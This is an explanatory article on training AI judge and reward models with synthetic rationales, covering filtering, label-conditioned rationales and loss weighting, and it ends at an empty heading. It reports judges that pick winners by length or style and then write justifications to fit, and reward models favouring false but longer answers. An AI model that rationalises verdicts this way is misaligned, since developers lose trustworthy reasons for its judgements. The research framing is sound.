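# Training reward and judge models on synthetic rationales, and how label-aligned rationales affect generalisation

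## What judge models are and what a rationale adds

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other AI systems. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, to pick the best of several candidate answers, and to score another model's outputs during training. A judge in that last role is called a reward model, and the model that learns to raise its scores is called the policy. Many judges give reasons along with the score. Training such a judge requires example explanations, which are slow and expensive for people to write, so another language model usually writes them. These machine-written explanations are called synthetic rationales. Developers mostly either keep only the rationales that reach the answer human raters gave, or include that answer in the prompt used to generate them.

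Checking that a rationale agrees with the known answer is easy, but it does not show that the reasoning is sound. A judge fine-tuned on rationales checked only this way may do well on familiar material and badly on new material, or reach correct verdicts for bad reasons. Published results conflict on how much this matters and on whether training on rationales works better than training on labels alone.

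### Preference data and the scalar reward model

Judges learn from preference data. Each record holds a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better response. The label usually comes from people, but sometimes from another model or an automatic check. A reference label is a label used as the correct answer in training or testing.

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which a user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A reads "Dolphin and shark." Response B reads "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." The reference label is A, because the user wanted two animals and B lists three.

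Few pairs are this clear. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on accuracy for some older preference datasets at 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagree with one another. A judge that differs from the reference label is therefore not always wrong.

To build a scalar reward model, a developer takes a language model, removes the layer that predicts words and puts in its place a linear layer that outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things by paired comparison, turns two such numbers into a probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$:

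$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so a single score has no meaning by itself. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

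Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preferences. It minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one. For the ocean pair, the loss falls from 1.31 when A scores one point below B to 0.31 when A scores one point above.

That procedure doesn't specify why A won, so the model can lower its loss with any feature that happens to separate winners from losers across the data. Length is a well-known example. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave one reward model three replies about Schrödinger's cat. The correct reply scored 4.48. A copy made false by changing "superposition" to "entanglement" scored 4.47, and a longer version of the false reply scored 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those scores give the correct reply a 45.5% chance of beating the long false one.

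### Judges that write their verdicts

A generative judge takes the prompt and the responses as text and writes its verdict, the final score or preference, as text too. The simplest verdict is a single token (a word or a piece of a word), such as "A" or "B". A generative judge can also give a graded score. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gave a model a maths problem and one proposed solution, asked whether the answer was correct, and used the probability of the token "Yes" as the score.

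Other generative judges write their reasons before giving a verdict. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, call these Thinking judges, and call those that give only a verdict Answer-Only judges. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly distinguishes critique-based models from probability-based ones.

A capable chat model can do either job from a prompt, without further training. This is called LLM-as-a-judge. On the ocean pair, the untrained judge that Mahan and colleagues tested picked B and repeated several times that B was more detailed. A judge they had trained picked A, giving the reason that it "directly answers the question".

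The basic way to train a generative judge is supervised fine-tuning. The developer supplies an input and a target text. At each position in the target, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the input and the target so far. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the token in the target more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as a per-token update. The model learns to imitate the target, and no step tests whether the target is true.

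In label-only training on the ocean pair, the target is just the letter A. With a rationale, the target might read: "The user asked for two species. Response A names two and Response B names three. A." The model then learns, by the same next-token rule, to produce the two sentences of argument as well as the letter.

Many newer training methods add reinforcement learning. The judge writes its own rationale and verdict and is rewarded when the verdict matches the reference label, so this stage needs no target text. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a progression from prompting to supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse outputs), and most recently to reinforcement learning.

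### What developers hope to gain from reasons

Rationales are appealing partly because people can read them. If a judge gives a false reply about a cat a score of 4.66, the score alone doesn't show a developer what went wrong, but a sentence praising the reply's thoroughness suggests a possible cause. However, the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the verdict. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* that a judge rewarded only for correct verdicts can choose a winner by length or style and then generate criteria that support the choice. They call this post-hoc rationalisation.

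A rationale also lets a judge model do more computation to reach its verdict, if it comes before the verdict. A language model does roughly a fixed amount of computation for each token it outputs, so a judge that answers with its first token has little room to work through two long responses. Writing 200 tokens first gives it far more computation, and each step can build on the text already written.

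Zhang and colleagues show the difference on a word problem about streaming subscriptions. Two services cost $10 each before a discount, but the proposed solution used $10 as the combined price. A conventional scoring model rated the solution 0.999 out of 1. Their judge, which writes its reasons before scoring, recomputed the combined price, found the error and gave a score of 0.0015. They picked this example to illustrate the method, so it shows that writing reasons first can help a judge catch an error, but not how often it does.

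In a broader test, Mahan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, before fine-tuning, agreed with held-out preference labels 52.25% of the time when it answered immediately, barely above chance, and 67.75% of the time when it reasoned first. Fine-tuning on labels alone, without rationales, raised agreement to about 73 or 74%. Ordinary training can therefore more than make up for the lack of a rationale when the model judges data similar to its training data.

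Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, estimate that the extra tokens make a generative judge use more than 100 times the computation of a scalar reward model for a single judgement. Their best generative judges beat their best scalar models by 1.8 points on one standard test and 1.4 on another. Averaging 32 judgements widened the lead but multiplied the computation by another 32. The two kinds of judge started from different base models, so the rationales may not account for all of these modest gains.

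The more ambitious hope is that rationales will help judges generalise. A judge that has learned to check whether an answer contains the number of items the user asked for could apply the same check to a request for three rivers, whereas one that has learned to prefer shorter answers will fail when the correct answer is longer. Results in mathematics are somewhat encouraging. Zhang and colleagues trained a reason-first judge on grade-school problems and used it to choose among 32 candidate solutions to much harder competition problems. The share solved rose from 28% to 44.6%.

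*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* seems too broad in presenting better generalisation as a general advantage of generative reward models over those that only output scores. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that gave reasons before their answers were more accurate on a fixed test than answer-only judges at every size they tried, but usually worse at training a policy to write stories. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment does not show that the reasons caused the reversal.

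### Three meanings of "aligned"

Writers on judge training use "aligned" for at least three properties of a rationale. These often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, so the word needs a qualifier from here on.

A rationale is *label-aligned* if it reaches the same conclusion as the reference label, however good or bad its reasons are. For the ocean pair, any text that ends by choosing A is label-aligned.

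A *label-conditioned* rationale comes from a model that had the reference label in its prompt. The term describes how the rationale was produced, not what it contains, so a rationale can be label-aligned without being label-conditioned. For example, *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) withholds the label while a model writes, then discards every rationale whose verdict disagrees with the label, leaving a set of *filtered* rationales.

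Agreement with *human reasons* is stricter, because the rationale must cite the considerations that the raters based their choice on. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, on a request for short advertisements. Both models picked the response that human experts preferred, so a test that checked only the verdict would have scored them the same. The experts had given four reasons, including a missing product name and a broken length limit. o3 gave three of these reasons, while o3-mini gave none and cited emoji and clear labelling instead.

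Suppose the raters chose A in the ocean pair because B named too many animals. Four invented rationales then come out as follows.

| Rationale | Label in the writer's prompt? | Conclusion matches the label? | Reason matches the raters'? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The user asked for two. A names two, B names three. A is better." | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "A is shorter and more elegant. A is better." | Yes | Yes | No |
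| "B names three animals, not two, but the extra detail helps. B is better." | No | No | Yes |

The top two rows contain identical text, so a reader cannot tell which one is label-conditioned. The distinction matters over thousands of examples, because a model with the answer in its prompt can write fluent rationales for pairs it could not have judged unaided, and those rationales enter the training data with the rest.

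Real rationales are also messier than the invented ones. In Mahan and colleagues' example, the trained judge that chose A first criticised it because it "only mentions two examples", which is what the user had requested. Its rationale then included the point that B named three, and it reached the correct verdict. The rationale is label-aligned, but it contains a bad reason as well as the right one. Common training methods do little to separate the two because, according to *R-Align* (2026), recent generative judges are typically trained on whether the verdict is correct, with no check on whether the reasoning is valid.

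### Familiar data, unfamiliar data and the common benchmarks

An in-distribution test uses examples from the same source as the training data that were not used in training. An out-of-distribution test uses examples from a different source, which may have different kinds of prompts, responses from different models, or labels from different raters. Accuracy can differ greatly between the two. In one of Mahan and colleagues' experiments, a scalar reward model trained on maths, code and logic agreed with about 94% of held-out labels from the same dataset. On the reasoning questions of a different benchmark, RewardBench, it did worse than chance, while the language model without this training scored 76.6%.

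Whether a benchmark counts as out-of-distribution depends on what the judge was trained on. Five sources recur in this literature:

- RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 prompts in chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, each with one chosen and one rejected response.
- RewardBench 2, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built as a harder successor, has 1,865 prompts in six domains, mostly with one correct response among four.
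- HelpSteer3, whose preference portion comes from Wang and colleagues, has 40,476 human comparisons with brief written justifications, and researchers use it for both training and testing.
- JudgeBench, which Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, designed around objective correctness, has 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and tests each pair in both orders.
- RM-Bench, from Liu and colleagues, pairs correct responses with subtly wrong ones and varies length and formatting, so that the wrong response sometimes has the more attractive style.

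The strongest models exceed 95% on the original RewardBench, but Wang and colleagues point out that some of its correct maths answers have a distinctive format that the incorrect ones lack, so a judge can pick the right answer without doing the maths. Of the five, only HelpSteer3 records why people preferred a response. The standard scores on the other four measure only verdicts, so a judge can get full marks with poor reasons.

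## How synthetic rationales are made to agree with labels

The language model that generates a judge's training rationales is called the writer here. Each rationale has to end in the reference label, because training on a rationale that supports B but ends with A as the verdict would teach the judge to contradict itself. Methods for ensuring this agreement differ mainly in whether the writer is given the label before it generates the rationale.

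### Copying a stronger model's explanations

Some early open judges learned from explanations written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) wanted a cheap judge that could score a response against any rubric a user supplied, such as whether a non-expert could follow it. They had no human labels for thousands of rubrics, so GPT-4 produced nearly all the data. They wrote 50 rubrics by hand, each describing what earns each score from 1 to 5, and GPT-4 expanded them to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 user instructions for each rubric, each with a reference answer worth a 5. For each of the 20,000 instructions, it wrote five more responses, one per score, and feedback explaining each score.

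In that last step, the prompt gave GPT-4 a score and asked for a response that would earn it, with feedback that explained the score and ended by stating it. Both the responses and the rationales are therefore label-conditioned. For the ocean question from the previous section, a request for a 2 on following instructions might produce "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins", with feedback that it names three animals when the user wanted two. The feedback is probably right about the flaw, since GPT-4 put it there. The label is less reliable, because it records only the requested score. If GPT-4 is asked for a 2 and writes a response worth a 4, the label is still 2 and the feedback still justifies a 2.

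Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat 13B on the 100,000 records, with the feedback placed before the score. On 45 rubrics, its scores correlated with human raters' scores at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. People preferred its feedback to GPT-4's 58.67% of the time, although it tended to be overly critical. The test conditions were fairly favourable, because the model was given a reference answer for every item and one of the three test sets came from the same GPT-4 procedure as the training data.

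Inventing the responses along with the scores doesn't help a developer who already has real responses and human labels and lacks only the reasons.

### Keeping the rationales that reach the right verdict

With real labels, the developer can make filtered rationales by rejection sampling: draw samples from a writer that can't see the label, and throw away those with the wrong verdict. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, set out a version that later work on judges borrowed. Their model answered arithmetic, common-sense and school maths questions and did not judge anything, but the steps carry over:

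1. Show the model a few worked examples with rationales, followed by a new question.
2. Have it write a rationale and an answer.
3. Keep the rationale if the answer is correct.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept.
5. Go back to step 1 with the fine-tuned model, and continue until accuracy stops rising.

Nobody reads the rationales to check them. Zelikman and colleagues instead assume that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones, which is plausible on average but false in many individual cases. In one question from their appendix, a squirrel is running to its home, and the model has to say where a small dog is likely to be barking. The model argued "Squirrels are not small dogs" and concluded "tree". A rationale like this passes because the answer is correct.

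Mahan and colleagues used the same filter on preference pairs. Their untrained judge picked B on the ocean pair, praising its detail, so the filter would discard that rationale. If every further sample also picks B, the pair drops out of the training set, although the judge gets it wrong and would have learned from it. If one sample picks A, the filter keeps it, whether it justifies the choice by counting the animals or by calling A "shorter and more elegant".

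The filter thus skews the data towards cases the writer already handles. In STaR, the loop stalls because questions the model always fails contribute nothing to training. The final filtered set covered 69.7% of the common-sense training questions but only 25% of the school maths problems.

Mahan and colleagues also trained on rationales that reached the wrong verdict. They matched these with rationales that reached the right one, and used direct preference optimisation to train the judge to favour the latter. If every rationale sampled for a response pair reaches the wrong verdict, the pair still drops out of the training data, because there are none that reached the right verdict to match them with.

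### Counting the lucky passes

A writer choosing between two responses will be right half the time by guessing. Suppose it knows the answer, for good reasons, on a share $k$ of the pairs and guesses on the rest, and that a guess matches the label with probability $g$. Then

$$\text{share that passes} = k + (1-k)\,g, \qquad \text{guesses among the passes} = \frac{(1-k)\,g}{k + (1-k)\,g}$$

Take 100 pairs of which the writer knows 50. Those 50 pass, and so do 25 of the 50 guesses. So 75% of the samples pass the filter, and a third of the kept rationales are justifications for a coin flip. More possible verdicts make luck rarer:

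| Verdict, with the writer knowing half the answers | Chance that a guess matches | Samples that pass | Guesses among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two responses | 1 in 2 | 75% | 33% |
| One of five options | 1 in 5 | 60% | 17% |
| Ten-point score, guessing blindly | 1 in 10 | 55% | 9% |
| Ten-point score, guessing among three neighbouring scores | 1 in 3 | 67% | 25% |

The third row makes a ten-point score look much safer than it is. A writer with a vague sense that a response is decent will guess 6, 7 or 8, so the fourth row applies. Requiring an exact match on ten points also discards some sound rationales, such as one that ends in a 6 when the human score was 7. Accepting any score within one point would keep that rationale, but would raise a blind guesser's chance of passing from 10% to as much as 30%.

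The formula can also estimate the share of lucky guesses from a pass rate. If STaR's common-sense model guessed at random among five options whenever it did not have the answer, its pass rate of 69.7% implies that it answered about 62% of the questions correctly without guessing, and that about 11% of the kept rationales came from lucky guesses. A similar pass rate on preference pairs implies many more lucky guesses, because a random choice between two options is right half the time. Mahan and colleagues' untrained judge scored 67.75% when it reasoned first. If all its errors were unlucky guesses, it judged only 35.5% of the pairs correctly without guessing, and 48% of its passing rationales came from guesses.

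That 48% is a worst case, because many errors are systematic. A judge that always prefers the more detailed response will choose B on the ocean pair every time, so it will never reach the correct label by chance. Still, when Mahan and colleagues fine-tuned this model on its own filtered rationales, its agreement with the labels was 67.4%, about the same as before. A training set made up of judgments the model could already make, plus some lucky guesses, would have that effect, though the experiment doesn't establish that this was the cause. Zelikman and colleagues had warned that binary decisions "yield many poor rationales" and left open how to filter them.

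Suppose 10 of the 100 two-way labels are wrong, split evenly between the 50 pairs the writer knows and the 50 it guesses. Of the 50 it knows, 45 pass and 5 fail even though their reasoning is sound. Of the 50 guesses, 25 pass as before, and on average 2.5 of these defend a wrong label. Of the 70 rationales that pass, 36% are guesses and 3.6% argue for the wrong side.

The filter reduces the share of wrong labels from 10% to under 4%, but it also discards some of the writer's best rationales. The reduction depends on the writer's errors being unrelated to the raters' errors. If both are biased towards longer responses, a wrong label that favours the longer response will easily pass the filter, accompanied by a fluent argument that length is a merit.

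### Inferring the reasons behind human ratings

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, applied rejection sampling to human ratings of short stories, student essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot replies. These datasets contain scores on a graded scale, such as 1 to 5 for how engaging a story is, but not the rater's reasoning. The researchers call this missing reasoning a thinking trace and try to reconstruct it with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

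Where a dataset had several ratings per item, the researchers removed items on which the raters disagreed strongly and took the median rating for the rest. They then gave each item, with the original rating guidelines, to DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b, which both show their full reasoning. Each model produced 16 reasoning traces per item, and the researchers kept the first whose rating matched the human one. In one example, the model rates a story 2 for engagement because the scenes jump around and the plot is hard to follow. A human rater may well have reasoned the same way, but the matching score can't confirm it, and a rating pooled from several people may not reflect any single line of reasoning.

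Drawing 16 samples per item keeps more of the hard items, but also more rationales that match the label by luck. A blind guesser on a five-point scale matches the label once in 5 tries on average, but the chance of at least one match in 16 tries is $1 - 0.8^{16}$, or 97%. If the writer knows half the answers and guesses the rest, 49% of the items kept would have a guessed rationale, up from 17% with a single try. On a two-way choice, the figure with 16 samples is 50%, because practically every pair finds a match. Real figures should be lower, because samples from one model on the same item resemble each other. Zelikman and colleagues saw a similar effect when they sampled more often and more randomly. The model reached more correct answers by incorrect reasoning, and training on the results made it worse. In arithmetic, its working degenerated into nonsense.

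Zhang and colleagues nevertheless trained useful judges. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model separately on eight rating tasks, with the trace before the rating. They measured the judges' agreement with people using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank items identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

| Judge | Average tau over eight tasks | Story complexity | Story engagement |
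|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.197 | 0.177 | 0.275 |
| Fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 traces and ratings | 0.281 | 0.463 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on gpt-oss-120b traces and ratings | 0.280 | 0.460 | 0.179 |
| Fine-tuned on ratings alone | 0.191 | 0.329 | 0.166 |

Agreement improved on average, but unevenly, and 0.28 is still weak. Engagement got worse with either set of traces, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a possible shortage of good examples. In the last row's comparison, the base model had already been trained to reason before answering, and fine-tuning on bare ratings removed that habit. Its poor score may reflect the lost reasoning more than any advantage of the filtered traces. Since neither arm used unfiltered traces, the comparison also can't show how much the filter contributed.

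The traces can also help models whose weights a developer can't change. A language model used common patterns in the traces to write clearer rating guidelines, with explicit steps and fuller descriptions of each score. Four large models, including GPT-5, then rated items with the new guidelines. Their average tau rose from 0.316 to 0.361 with guidelines based on DeepSeek-R1's traces. An occasional trace that reaches the right label by luck probably does less harm here, because the guidelines draw on dozens of traces.

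Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method works less well on items where the writer's judgement is far from the human raters'. All 16 attempts at such an item may fail to match the raters' label, in which case the item gets no trace.

### Showing the writer the label

Zelikman and colleagues used a method they call rationalization to handle the cases that the filter discards. For each question the model had answered incorrectly, they marked the correct option in the prompt and asked for a rationale in the usual style. If the new attempt ended in the right answer, they removed the hint and added the example to the training set, so that it read as though the model had worked out the answer unaided.

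Ordinary sampling draws rationales $r$ from $p(r \mid x)$, where $x$ is the question, and the filter keeps those that end in the correct answer $y$. Rationalization gives the model $y$ as a hint, so it draws from $p(r \mid x, y)$. If the model reaches $y$ without the hint once in 1,000 attempts, filtering takes about 1,000 samples to get one rationale, while the model with the hint will usually produce one on the first try.

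Adding hinted rationales raised the share of common-sense training data in use from 69.7% to 86.7%, and accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. Fine-tuning the same model on answers alone gave 60% accuracy. On school maths, hinted rationales were used for only 0.5% of the training problems, and accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Knowing the final number seems to have done little to help this small model find the steps that lead to it.

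The obvious danger is that a rationale may not support its conclusion. In some runs, Zelikman and colleagues left hinted examples in the training prompts, and the model learned that the marked option was always the answer. In one question, Billy buys coffee while he waits for his wife to arrive from France. The options include "airport" and "train station", with "train station" marked as the answer. The model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, but concluded that Billy was at the train station.

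That question is doubtful, as the paper notes, and hints do the most harm on doubtful questions. An unaided model would probably answer "airport" and the filter would drop the question, whereas a hinted model has to justify "train station". A stronger model would do this smoothly, perhaps by mentioning the Eurostar, which would make the flawed rationale much harder to spot.

For the ocean pair, a writer told that A won might look for A's advantage and notice the request for two animals. That would improve on the filter, which may discard the pair. But the writer might also settle for "shorter and more elegant". This procedure would also produce a rationale for all 100 pairs in the earlier calculation, including the 10 with wrong labels. Mahan and colleagues found that a judge trained on label-conditioned rationales did well on familiar data but scored below the untrained model on RewardBench.

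Zhang and colleagues tried a stricter variant for writer models that hide their reasoning. The writer sees the human rating and explains it. The researchers then remove every mention of the rating and ask another model whether the remaining reasoning still leads to it. Billy's rationale would fail this test because its argument points to the airport. "A is shorter and more elegant" would pass because it clearly favours A. The check tests whether the argument fits the verdict, not whether it is true or important. They tested this variant only for rewriting guidelines, on three tasks. On story engagement, it gave a tau of 0.330, compared with 0.380 with ordinary traces and 0.303 with the original guidelines. On the other two tasks, it came close to the ordinary traces.

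### Training a separate model to write justifications

A general-purpose model asked to justify a label has no particular training in how people justify theirs. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) trained a model specifically for this task. Their preference-proving model takes a prompt, two responses and the label, and writes a justification for the label. To build it, they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3's comparisons and written reasons. They argue that learning to explain a given preference should take far less data than learning to predict preferences.

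For each labelled pair, the specialist writes four candidate justifications, and a formula picks one. For a justification $z$, a pair $s$ and a label $l$, the score is

$$\text{Score} = -\frac{\log \pi(z \mid s, l)}{\log \pi(z)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the specialist assigns to the text. Both logarithms are negative, so the score is too, and a score nearer zero is better. Suppose two candidates each have a log-probability of −80 when the model sees the pair and the label. One is boilerplate ("Response A is more helpful and better written"), with a log-probability of −100 on its own, and scores −0.8. The other mentions sharks and the number two, which would be surprising out of the blue. Its log-probability alone is −200, so it scores −0.4 and wins.

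This formula is a sensible way to filter out generic text, and results improved as the number of candidates rose from one to four, then levelled off. But it doesn't test whether the text is true, so a specific but mistaken complaint about response B could be selected as easily as a correct one. It also favours text that relies on the label, because the label is in the numerator.

Wang and colleagues used the specialist to add rationales to a million labelled pairs from existing datasets. They then trained the judge, GRAM-R², on the pairs and their rationales, starting from Llama 3.1 8B. The judge is not given the label and has to produce the rationale before the verdict.

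The authors then put the judge through three rounds of self-training on data from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, without preference labels. In each round, the judge predicted labels for 750,000 pairs, the authors kept the 500,000 with the highest-confidence predictions, and the specialist wrote a justification for each predicted label. They then trained the judge again on all the data collected so far. Finally, they fine-tuned it on HelpSteer3's human-written reasons.

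The unlabelled rounds have no reference label to catch a mistake. If the judge prefers the three-animal answer with high confidence, the specialist will write a rationale for that preference and the judge will train on it. A confidence threshold doesn't remove such mistakes, because it filters out only the pairs on which the judge has low confidence. Wang and colleagues found that keeping 500,000 pairs per round worked better than keeping 300,000 or 700,000. They attribute the worse result at 700,000 to added noise from less certain labels.

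The finished judge scored well:

| Judge, starting from Llama 3.1 8B | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model, same million labels | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| Generative judge, same labels, no rationales | 79.2% | 76.9% |
| GRAM-R², one judgement | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| GRAM-R², vote over 16 judgements | 86.1% | 81.6% |

Wang and colleagues report that GRAM-R² beats the two simpler models by 10.1 and 6.9 points on RM-Bench. These gains correspond to its 16-vote score, and with a single judgement they fall to 9.7 and 6.5. The simpler models were also trained without the Stack Exchange data and the human-written reasons, so the gains can't be attributed entirely to synthetic rationales. A closer comparison is a version of GRAM-R² that self-trained on predicted labels without rationales. It scored 80.4%, so the rationales added 5.3 points. Another version, in which the judge wrote its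 own rationales during the unlabelled rounds, scored 84.1%, so using the specialist instead added 1.6 points.

Wang and colleagues used GRAM-R² to train a policy whose responses beat a standard set of reference answers 15.6% of the time, as judged by GPT-4. The win rate was 11.6% for a policy trained against the generative judge without rationales.

Judges' scores depended a good deal on which model wrote the justifications they were trained on. In a smaller experiment with 100,000 labelled pairs, Wang and colleagues compared specialist writers of several sizes with two much stronger general models that they only prompted for justifications. Judges trained on GPT-4o's justifications scored 64.7% on RM-Bench, and those trained on DeepSeek-R1's scored 66.2%. Judges scored 72.6% with a specialist based on Llama 3.1 8B, 74.3% with the 14-billion-parameter specialist, and only 74.8% with one more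 than twice that size. All of these writers saw the label, so label conditioning alone can't explain the differences. Unlike the prompted models, the specialists had learned from human reasons, but they had also picked up HelpSteer3's format and style. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether their justifications contained better reasons or were written in a style that is easier for a small judge to learn.

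## What the training loss teaches, and why the order of reasons and verdict matters

Supervised fine-tuning treats a filtered rationale and a label-conditioned one alike, as text to imitate. Most of the judges described so far trained on rationale-first targets, in which the rationale $r$, with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$, comes between the input $x$ and the verdict $y$. The loss on one example is then the sum of two terms:

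$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}) \;-\; \log p(y \mid x, r)$$

The first term is small when the judge predicts the rationale well from the input, and the second is small when it predicts the verdict well from the input and that same rationale. Neither term measures how good the judge's verdicts are when it writes its own rationale, as it has to after training.

### One token in 201

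Training software usually divides this sum by the number of tokens. *VCORE* (2025), which proposes weighting tokens differently, describes this average as treating every token as equally informative and reliable. If the rationale has 200 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict gets 1/201 of the weight, or about 0.5%, compared with all of it in label-only training.

Suppose training raises a judge's confidence in the right verdict from 50% to 99%. The verdict term falls from 0.69 to 0.01, which lowers the averaged loss by 0.0034. The judge could get the same reduction by making every rationale token 0.34% more probable, for example by raising a probability of 50% to 50.17%. Learning a few phrases that the rationale writer uses often might lower the loss by as much.

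Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, measured how much this can reduce the performance of a guardrail, a model that labels user prompts as safe or unsafe. They compared the usual average with a loss that takes a separate average for each part of the target, including the reasoning and the label, and then adds the averages. This gives a one-word label the same weight as the reasoning, however long the reasoning is. F1 scores penalise both misses and false alarms. The table gives F1 scores for detecting unsafe prompts, for guardrails tested on the kind of data they were trained on.

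| Training target and loss | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, usual average | 83.9 | 88.0 | 81.3 |
| Reasoning first, usual average | 83.6 | 87.4 | 52.6 |
| Reasoning first, separate averages | 86.8 | 89.2 | 83.3 |

When the loss was averaged in the usual way, adding reasoning made results slightly worse on two datasets and much worse on the third. When each part of the output was averaged separately, reasoning improved results on all three. Islam and colleagues didn't test separate averages without reasoning, so some of the gain might come from the new loss alone. The exact weights on the parts made little difference.

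*Balanced Thinking* (2026) applies a similar remedy to models that answer questions about images. It gradually shifts the loss weight from the reasoning to the answer during training, because the loss on a long chain of reasoning can otherwise outweigh the loss from a wrong answer.

### How a rationale gives away the verdict

The guardrail's reasoning came from a model that had not seen the label. A further problem arises when the model writing the rationale has seen it, because the rationale $R(x, y)$ then depends on the label $y$ as well as the input $x$. In training, this argument for $y$ comes before the verdict token, so the judge can predict $y$ from the side the argument favours, without comparing the two responses. The verdict term of the loss then drops almost to zero and provides little training signal.

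At test time nobody supplies the argument. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the judge's own rationale favours the right side, and $a$ the share in which its verdict follows its rationale. With two possible verdicts,

$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a + (1-q)(1-a)$$

In training, every rationale favours the right response, so $q = 1$, and a judge that follows the text 99% of the time gets 99% of the verdicts right. Suppose that on 100 new pairs, the judge's own rationale favours the right response 70 times. It would get 69.3 verdicts right by following good rationales and 0.3 by departing from bad ones, for an accuracy of 69.6%. Following the text perfectly would raise that only to 70%. Improving much further requires better rationales, which the verdict term can no longer help produce.

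The rationale term can still teach the judge a little about which response to prefer, because the judge has to pick a side somewhere in the rationale. If the rationales begin "Response A is better because", it picks at the letter A, before writing any reasons. That letter has the same 0.5% weight as the verdict had, and most of the tokens around it reflect choices of wording.

In principle, none of this has to hurt. The rules of probability give

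$$p(r \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, r) = p(y \mid x)\,p(r \mid x, y)$$

The left side is the rationale-first order, and the right side is the label-first order, where the verdict comes before the reasons. A model that fitted the data perfectly would have the same total loss in both orders and would produce each verdict as often in one as in the other. Real judge models fit the data imperfectly, and in the rationale-first order a mistake early in the text carries through to the verdict.

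Filtered rationales also reveal the verdict, since they argue for the label. But their writer reached that verdict from the input alone, so a judge of similar ability has some chance of doing so too. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, isolated this difference in mathematics. They had Qwen3-8B solve 935 problems twice, once given only the problem and once given the correct answer as well and asked for reasoning that reaches it. They kept only solutions that reached the correct answer, then fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.

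On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy trained on unaided solutions scored 95.1%, about the same as before training, while the copy trained on answer-conditioned solutions scored 78.9%. On harder olympiad problems, they scored 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively. Every solution in both sets had passed the same correctness filter, so the filter could not have prevented the drop.

Much of the damage came from solutions that stated the answer early. A model trained only on solutions that gave the answer in the first fifth of the text scored 64.2%. Lee and colleagues then deleted only the line where the answer first appeared in each of these solutions and trained again. The score rose to 88.8%.

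The loss of accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It was 16.2 points when the model was shown the answer and asked to argue towards it, but only about one point when the model was shown the answer without being asked to argue for it. Asking the model to derive the answer before stating it left a loss of 4.3 points. Writers of judge rationales usually get the harmful kind of prompt, since they are asked to explain why the label is right.

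Judges may be an exception. Lee and colleagues found no penalty on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, and a judge's verdict is also a choice among a few options. However, those models had trained on maths solutions, so the result doesn't show what would happen to a model trained on label-conditioned arguments for multiple-choice answers, which would be a closer parallel to a judge.

Telling a model not to reveal the label in its rationale may not stop the label from shaping what it writes. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a visible answer reduces a model's uncertainty about each next token of its reasoning. When they firmly instructed the model not to reveal the answer, slightly fewer of the answer's words appeared in the text, but the answer's influence on the next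 token rose by 11%. Having the model first plan the reasoning as abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio" without the number, cut that influence by 30%.

### A test on dementia prediction

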